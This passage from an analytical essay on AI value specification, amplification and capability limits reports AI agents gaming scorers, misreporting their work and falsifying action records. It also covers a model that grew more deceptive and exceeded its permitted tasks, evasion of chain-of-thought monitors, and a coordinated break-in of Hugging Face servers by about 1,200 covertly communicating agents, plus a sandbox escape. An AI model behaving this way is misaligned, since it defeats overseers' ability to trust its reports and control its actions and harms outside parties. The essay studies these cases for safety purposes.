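Rogero's short answer applies the circular problem in the premise about aims to all of alignment. Greenblatt's weaker standard avoids part of that problem. A court interpreter has to translate accurately, admit when she is unsure and stop when the judge tells her to, but she doesn't have to share the defendant's view of the case. People can describe those duties without a complete account of what they value. Carlsmith similarly argues that people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics, so they may not need many new philosophical ideas to build one that can do conceptual work on alignment.

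An honest assistant still has to make some value judgments. If it condenses 400 objections to a draft into ten pages, it has to decide which ones matter. Rogero's point about conflicting instructions applies here, but it is less of a problem than in other research, because people want the assistant to report conflicts between values. If a draft has 500 clauses and each raises three conflicts, one person spending 20 minutes on each conflict could settle all 1,500 in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Conflicts that the assistant settles without noticing or mentioning them are a more serious problem.

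The claim that people can't presume an AI has good aims still holds, but for a different reason. People can describe an honest assistant even if they don't know their own values, but they can't presume they have one because, as Rogero also complains, nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal, even a modest one. They would need evidence that a given system is honest, or a way to check its work that doesn't depend on its honesty.

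### Which claims about values people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science they also have to interpret experiments or check mathematics, which takes more judgment, but they have a good record at it. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people's record is much weaker. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in this last category because physicists could test it.

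The jobs involved in value specification fall into all three categories.

| Job | How people could check the result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising opinions | Ask the people who hold them | Number-go-up |
| Finding statements a divided group accepts | Let the group vote | Number-go-up |
| Predicting judgments in new cases | Compare with what real groups decide | Number-go-up, at a high price |
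| Drafting and testing a constitution | Compare each reported gap with the text | Partly normal science |
| Resolving conflicts through long reflection | Argue about the conclusion | Conceptual |
| Surviving optimisation by a far stronger system | Try somewhat stronger systems and extrapolate | Mostly conceptual |

As with the Habermas Machine, a statement that wins the vote may still be a poor guide for an AI. When an untrusted system works on a constitution, people can confirm that a gap it reports exists, but they can't confirm that there are no others.

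When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can sometimes judge whoever produced it. Carlsmith's example is a police investigator who believes Bob's detailed and consistent alibi, partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, his story would be very weak evidence. For AI, Carlsmith suggests studying how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. If people can check problems at the first two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on level one and see whether it still does well at level two. The result gives some evidence about how the model will do at level three, unless it is deliberately misleading them.

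Carlsmith's larger plan is to automate the checkable research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. He points out that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about which arguments are good, even though they disagree about the answers. Researchers could therefore try to get AI to produce philosophy as good as the best people's. Even if they succeeded, they would not have a specification of human values, because the best philosophers disagree about what is good.

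### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Anthropic has tested a case in which the AI's work can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result.

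The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that rises from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each problem and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed half of the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would be 33%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't score well by closing the gap on only the easiest test.

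For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference.

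In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of the chain Greenblatt hopes for, in which one system helps align its successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten behaviours.

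Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

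So people can get useful work from an assistant that sometimes cheats, provided that they control the test. The agents in this study were very good at reaching their targets, but people had already made the value judgments behind those targets. They had decided what counts as social bias or an invasion of privacy and had built tests to measure it. Chen and colleagues recommend this division of labour, with people choosing the tests and agents searching for methods. They also say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

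### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resembles the data a model normally handles. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

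Reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they chose poor data and gave up good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". An assistant that checked a specification this way might try six unusual cases, find no problem and declare it safe.

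The two studies used the same model, so the task probably explains much of the difference in results. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic's agents could try many methods and keep the best, while each agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had one paper to submit. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two questions, and their graders had their own favoured approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

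They found no significant cheating. The agents tended to drop exciting claims when the evidence went against them, so their poor work came from bad judgment rather than bad aims. Good aims alone would not have made these agents useful for conceptual work on values.

The agents were better at criticizing research than at doing it. Each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach. A model that can't write a good specification might therefore still find faults in one that people have written. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, leaving someone else to decide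 which mattered.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Even an assistant with harmless aims can mislead people if they can't recognise its mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper is about alignment research, but choosing between theories of the good also fits this description well. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI's work on such tasks to be harder to find than errors in people's work. One reason is that training on approval leaves in place the errors that judges miss, as in the earlier calculation about approved proposals. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, or rely on arguments that no person can follow.

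Another problem with using many copies of one assistant is that they share their training and many of their weaknesses. Suppose ten copies look for flaws in a draft and each overlooks 30% of them. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would overlook only about six flaws in a million. But if a third of the flaws each one overlooks lie in a blind spot common to all of them, ten copies together will overlook 10% of the flaws, and so will 1,000 copies. Human reviewers can share blind spots too, as people in past centuries did about slavery.

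Amplification doesn't remove this difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people split a hard question into parts, some parts still take judgment, as the question of time preference did in the public transit example. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. People then have to combine the answers, and to do that, they need to know how far the answers depend on the same assumptions. Ten arguments for a value count for much less if they all rely on one doubtful premise.

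Science has survived many errors of judgment because later work exposed them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment errors may not be caught in time, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. People can correct a mistake in a value specification later only if the system that follows it still lets them change the text.

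### Candour in the newest models

Candour is easier to test than motive, because testers can compare a model's account of its actions with a record of them. The results so far are mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from 2026 in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. This is a bad sign for value specification, because parts of that task may also be impossible. If two values can't be reconciled, people need an assistant that will tell them so instead of inventing a solution.

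Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, to see how it reached an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this text had become less informative, describing a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI says Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to try. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

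These findings are compatible, but the first makes the second harder to interpret. A model might break fewer rules because it has better aims or because it recognises that it is being tested, and testers would look for the difference partly in its reasoning. Losing that evidence matters most for conceptual work, because when people can't check a conclusion about values, they have to rely more on evidence about how the model reached it.

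Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

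Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Yet it was better at complex work and less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The press accounts rely on the Wall Street Journal and give no rates, so the size of the change is unclear.

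This counts against the hope that the weaker standard will be easy to meet. An assistant that misreports its actions and exceeds its instructions fails Greenblatt's test, whatever its views on human values. This behaviour also fits Rogero's expectation that good behaviour may not last as capability grows, although one model is not enough to show a trend. But OpenAI's tests found the problem before release and the company acted on the results, as people would have to do when working with systems they don't trust.

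Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour and train the same underlying model further, rewarding correct behaviour. Such training could make the next version more honest, or only make it look more honest in tests. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought. The model stopped expressing them but went on cheating.

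An assistant that is reliably honest about its actions could still misreport its reasons. If it says that it read 400 objections, its overseers can check the log, but no log can confirm that it recommended a clause because the clause best reflects what people care about.

### Help that does not require trust

People can accept some kinds of help without believing anything the assistant says about itself. Prediction is the clearest case. The assistant writes down what a group of citizens will decide about a new question, and someone seals the answer. The citizens then deliberate without talking to the assistant or seeing what it wrote. If it is right in 45 of 50 cases, it has shown that it can predict such groups, whatever its aims, because it had no way to persuade them to agree with it. People would still have to keep testing it, because an assistant could predict honestly in 50 cases and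 then lie about an important one that nobody would check.

Reported gaps are almost as safe to use, since people can check each one against the text. As with the provability oracle, the greater danger is that the assistant leaves some gaps out, and these could be the few most useful to it.

Researchers could try to measure what it leaves out. Carlsmith suggests planting errors in philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find them, and the same idea works for a draft specification. Suppose people plant 50 flaws, and the assistant reports 45 of them along with 18 real ones. Its detection rate is 90%, so the draft probably had about

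$$\frac{18}{0.9} = 20$$

real flaws, and two of them remain. The estimate assumes that the assistant tries equally hard on both kinds and that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones.

The second assumption is doubtful even for an honest assistant, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can imagine. If the man with the Outcome Pump had thought of falls, he could have tested an assistant by planting a clause that let his mother fall from a window, but he would not have planted one about a gas explosion.

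## Whether a capability limit survives combination and competition

Suppose developers have built an assistant that is capable enough to help and too weak to be dangerous. They will want to run many copies, since amplification gets strong answers by combining many weak assistants. They have to decide whether the limit on capability applies to each assistant or to the whole team. If it applies to each assistant, a thousand copies that are harmless alone might be dangerous together. If it applies to the team, the developers may have to keep the team too weak to help.

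Whether a team of copies can be useful and still safe depends on how fast each ability grows as copies are added. Suppose, using the invented scores from earlier, that a system becomes useful when it scores 70 for value reasoning and dangerous when it scores 60 for deception. A single copy of an assistant scores 50 and 30, so it is safe but not useful. If each doubling of the number of copies adds 3 points to the team's value reasoning, the team becomes useful at 128 copies, after seven doublings. If each doubling also adds 3 points to deception, the team scores 51 for deception at that size and is still safe. If each doubling instead adds 5 points to deception, the team becomes dangerous at 64 copies, before it is useful. Capping the team at 32 copies would keep it safe but leave its value reasoning at 65, which is too low to be useful.

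People who want to limit only the assistants therefore need the useful skills to combine about as well as the dangerous ones, or better. Amplification gives some reason to expect this because the human, H, does the combining. Copies of the assistant can answer questions about values without knowing that the others exist, but they would normally have to agree on a story to deceive H together.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

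In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's proposal, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky argued that a team of trustworthy assistants isn't necessarily trustworthy. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for one day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for producing Chinese replies. The man can't use the room to order the dinner he wants, because he doesn't know what the replies mean. Similarly, team members' good intentions don't guide work that none of them understands.

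His test case was a team whose members start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method of training neural networks, unless they were mechanically running some other program that understood it. That program might have aims of its own, and the members would not notice.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, AI becomes dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak assistants that don't optimise in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that if the members of a team carry out a dangerous search without realising it, "we're back to square one". He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding and trying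 simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Christiano (2019) poses much the same problem himself in *Capability amplification*. He imagines many copies of a person who has never learned calculus trying to write a good textbook on general relativity, with each copy working for only one day. One day may not be long enough for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across copies who each lack it. He calls this a hard problem. Some arguments about values may pose the same difficulty. If it takes a month of study to tell whether an evolutionary debunking argument succeeds, no assistant that works for a day can tell, and H will receive a verdict that nobody reached by understanding the argument.

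Christiano calls this kind of ceiling an "obstruction". It divides possible systems into two groups, and amplification can't raise any system in the lower group to the level of the upper group. A ceiling could help people who want a limit, because it might stop a team of AIs from becoming dangerous however many copies it included. But the proposal would fail if the hardest work on values required abilities above the ceiling.

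Yudkowsky's other main argument was that AI assistants able to imitate people closely enough to preserve their good character would already be very powerful, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, a program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one that imitates his play so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky doubted that any AI would be both safe and capable enough for the plan, which he expected to fail if developers used weak AIs and to kill them if they used a superintelligence.

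Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He thought poor imitations might make many mistakes without being dangerous, provided that a more capable overseer, itself an amplified team, could inspect how they worked. He considered such inspection a hard problem too. Later language models partly support his view, since they imitated everyday human judgment while still far from superintelligent. But Yudkowsky wanted imitations without hidden flaws, and nobody has shown that these models are free of them.

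He illustrated the difficulty with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. People can run the program to confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Similarly, people can check a clause in a specification against the cases they have thought of, but it is much harder to confirm that the clause has no other effects.

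### Whether the person in the loop limits the team

H takes part in every round of amplification, but Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, disputed in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that this makes the team merely an extended person. He compared H to a king with all-seeing ministers. H can't read everything, so the assistants have to summarise the information and predict where each option would lead. Armstrong argued that their wording could push H to any decision, even if every statement was true. The assistants wouldn't have to conspire, because a bias shared by all the copies would be enough. That weakens the hope that H's role in combining the answers prevents joint deception.

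H also sees a smaller share of the work as the team grows. Suppose H asks ten subquestions, each copy that receives one asks ten more, and each copy that receives one of those asks another ten. The team then produces 1,110 answers, and H reads ten of them, which is less than 1%.

Even the way H chooses among answers can teach assistants to manipulate. Suppose several copies of an assistant look for a plan, and H stops them as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The next assistant learns to imitate the result, so it learns to produce whatever H will accept fastest. Armstrong thought a few more rounds, perhaps four, could make the assistants extremely good at manipulating H. He also imagined a well-intentioned H who distrusts the people in charge of later rounds and uses the assistants to find phrases that will steer them, which later assistants would also learn to do.

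One person replied that the article Armstrong had worked from left out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's plan. Each assistant would learn to be helpful and to keep the user in control, and small errors in learning this might do less harm than small errors in learning values. The same person warned that this advantage might be illusory. Christiano took the worry seriously enough to award $5,000 to Wei Dai's post and the discussion around it, for points about how difficult corrigibility is to learn in small pieces, according to *Prize for probable problems*. Another reply to Armstrong came from someone working with Ought, which was trying out such schemes. They said that splitting a question produces small tasks that people can read, so people could find the moral questions among them and test those answers especially thoroughly.

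In a related discussion, a critic argued that an AI that can't yet model people as well as a typical person does is either dangerous or not generally useful. Christiano disagreed, at least if "dangerous" meant unacceptably dangerous. He distinguished an assistant that makes mistakes from one that tries to take control from its user. An assistant that makes mistakes could be below the danger threshold, but its mistakes might still end up in the specification.

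Armstrong said he would have written a very different post about a version of amplification that stops at a fixed point, such as A10, and uses H and the copies of A10 to work out human preferences. He could imagine that team being better at this than he was. So he did not rule out bounded amplification, but his warnings still apply to it, because H relies on summaries well before A10 and four rounds of learning what H accepts would fit within the limit.

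Keeping a person, H, in the loop therefore limits the team's actions more than its reasoning. If H must approve every message and program, the team can act no faster than H can read. This holds only while the assistants have no other way to reach the outside world or each other.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did not work in isolation as the company had intended. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves its success. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened, based on six days that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt spent investigating at OpenAI.

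The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they shared. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in the store by creating folders with the text as their names. About 1,200 agents joined in over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

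Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read a record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of agents tried to fool it. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, such as disabling their target to see what the system would load in its place.

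On 11 July the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

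This is evidence that dangerous skills can combine well. METR judged that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones even if it had run for a very long time. An agent in a group can sacrifice its own task to gain information for the others, which a lone agent can't do. The group also combined its work without a person's help. But METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents also never found a general way to cheat the scorer during the period METR studied.

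The incident is much weaker evidence about a small team under supervision. These agents were doing hacking tasks with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off, and about 95% of them ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An OpenAI researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents. The agents had a score to reach, and many could not reach it honestly. Most of these conditions do not apply to five assistants that discuss values and communicate only through H. METR's investigation also did not cover how large a group has to be before it behaves this way.

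The failure of isolation does apply here. OpenAI thought its agents couldn't communicate, but they did so through a tool for installing software. Developers who limit only the capabilities of individual assistants have to be right that the copies can't communicate with each other.

METR's investigation itself relied on AI summaries. The roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for the three investigators to read, so they used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing this didn't make clear in its report that the proposal was deceptive. A second analysing agent reviewed the report and suggested that it might have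 overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, though they couldn't rule it out. The analysing agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about, which resembles the shared bias Armstrong described. But the investigators say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so they had to accept some of this distortion.

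### The margin a limit needs

Developers can stop at a limit only if they know how close they are to it. Testing a system near the danger threshold can itself be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began as a test of hacking ability. METR cites a presentation in which OpenAI described an earlier sign of trouble, agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

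A system can also become more dangerous without learning new skills. OpenAI described a new model that, when it met a barrier, often kept trying and looked for ways around it. Previous models had stopped and returned to the user. Tests that measure only skill would miss this change.

Developers can misjudge the danger threshold as well as the system's capability, because the threshold depends on their safeguards. If those safeguards have an undiscovered weakness, developers will think the threshold is higher than it is. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,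 though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

A clean test record is much weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an assistant gets through 300 independent tests without misbehaving. If it acts the same way in real use, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean results less than 5% of the time. But suppose it recognised 270 of the tests and behaved well because of it. Only the other 30 are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and they show only that the rate is probably below 10%. If it kept recognising the same share of tests, the testers would need 3,000 to show that the rate is probably below 1%. They would also have to know which tests it had recognised, which is harder when its chain of thought is less informative, as in GPT-6 Astra.

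The agents in July reasoned a great deal about how a program would judge them. At least a fifth of those in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% falsified part of a record, though only in small trials. The agents were trying to look successful rather than weak, so the incident doesn't show that models fail tests on purpose. But a model that did so would also need to work out what a test measures and act on the answer.

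These uncertainties add up. In the most favourable row of the earlier table, a system that has just become useful scores 42 for deception, 18 points below the danger threshold of 60. Suppose developers are considering the training round that will take the system past the usefulness threshold. They allow 5 points for measurement error. The round might also overshoot by as much as 8 points of value reasoning, which would add 4.8 points of deception. If they think the system could be hiding another 10 points of deception skill, they need a margin of 19.8 points, which is more than the 18 available.

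In general, let $e$ be the measurement error, $\Delta v$ the largest overshoot, $h$ the skill that a model might hide, $k$ the rate at which deception grows with value reasoning, and $d$ the deception score at which danger begins. Developers can be confident of landing in the region only if

$$e + k\,\Delta v + h < d - 70k$$

In the example, the system would be safe just past the usefulness threshold, but the developers couldn't know that, so a careful company would stop before it had a useful assistant. Halving the size of the training step would reduce the required safety margin by 2.4 points, which is just enough to reach the threshold. If the developers plan to run many copies, they also need a margin for what the copies can do together.

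### Whether companies would stop

A cautious capability limit is no use if companies won't stop at it. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies have already ignored many warnings. Models have threatened users, cheated and tried to hide it, and resisted shutdown in experiments, and nobody can explain exactly why. The page infers that companies that kept going were never building AI only to study alignment. It adds that existing models give researchers enough to study for decades.

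That last point supports holding AI capability at a given level, although the website recommends abandoning the current approach to AI. The case for holding is strongest for the easier jobs in value specification, because people could spend years using existing models to collect opinions, predict judgments and look for gaps in drafts. It is weaker for the philosophical jobs, which no existing model has been shown to do.

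Companies did halt some AI work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped some work with its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. It also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Fortune noted that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. According to its *Path to Astra*, it began that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the measures.

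On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by December AISI had tested its newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

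Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next flagship model's pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and a model better aligned with human values, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continued. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January.

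So the claim that companies would pass through the region without stopping is too strong. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing its shares, when it had a strong reason to show investors rapid progress. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped their limits, and it resumed each time once it had improved its security. No company stopped because a model had reached a chosen level of capability, or committed to staying at that level until people had finished a specification.

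The pauses were also short compared with the work of specifying values. One person would need about three months to settle 1,500 conflicts in a draft specification, and the rules for allocating kidneys took 20 years. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-week pause delays progress by about 0.3 of a doubling, even if all progress stops during the pause.

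Some of the proposals from 30 November come closer to a lasting limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that he wanted the government to have the power to block training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Their proposal resembles bounded amplification applied to a whole industry, but its limits could still be well above the level at which a system becomes dangerous.

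Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, the United States had a voluntary accord from late September but no new law to enforce any of this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the costs and small ones can't. Supporters of regulation answer that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release.

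Voluntary restraint gets less reliable as the number of companies grows. If five companies each have a 90% chance of staying within a limit for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 59%. In practice, each company is more likely to stay within the limit if it expects the others to, which is a good argument for a law or an enforceable agreement. A single company could still keep its values assistants below the limit while it trained stronger models for other work. The assistants would be safe, but the stronger models might be in use before the assistants and their overseers had finished specifying human values.
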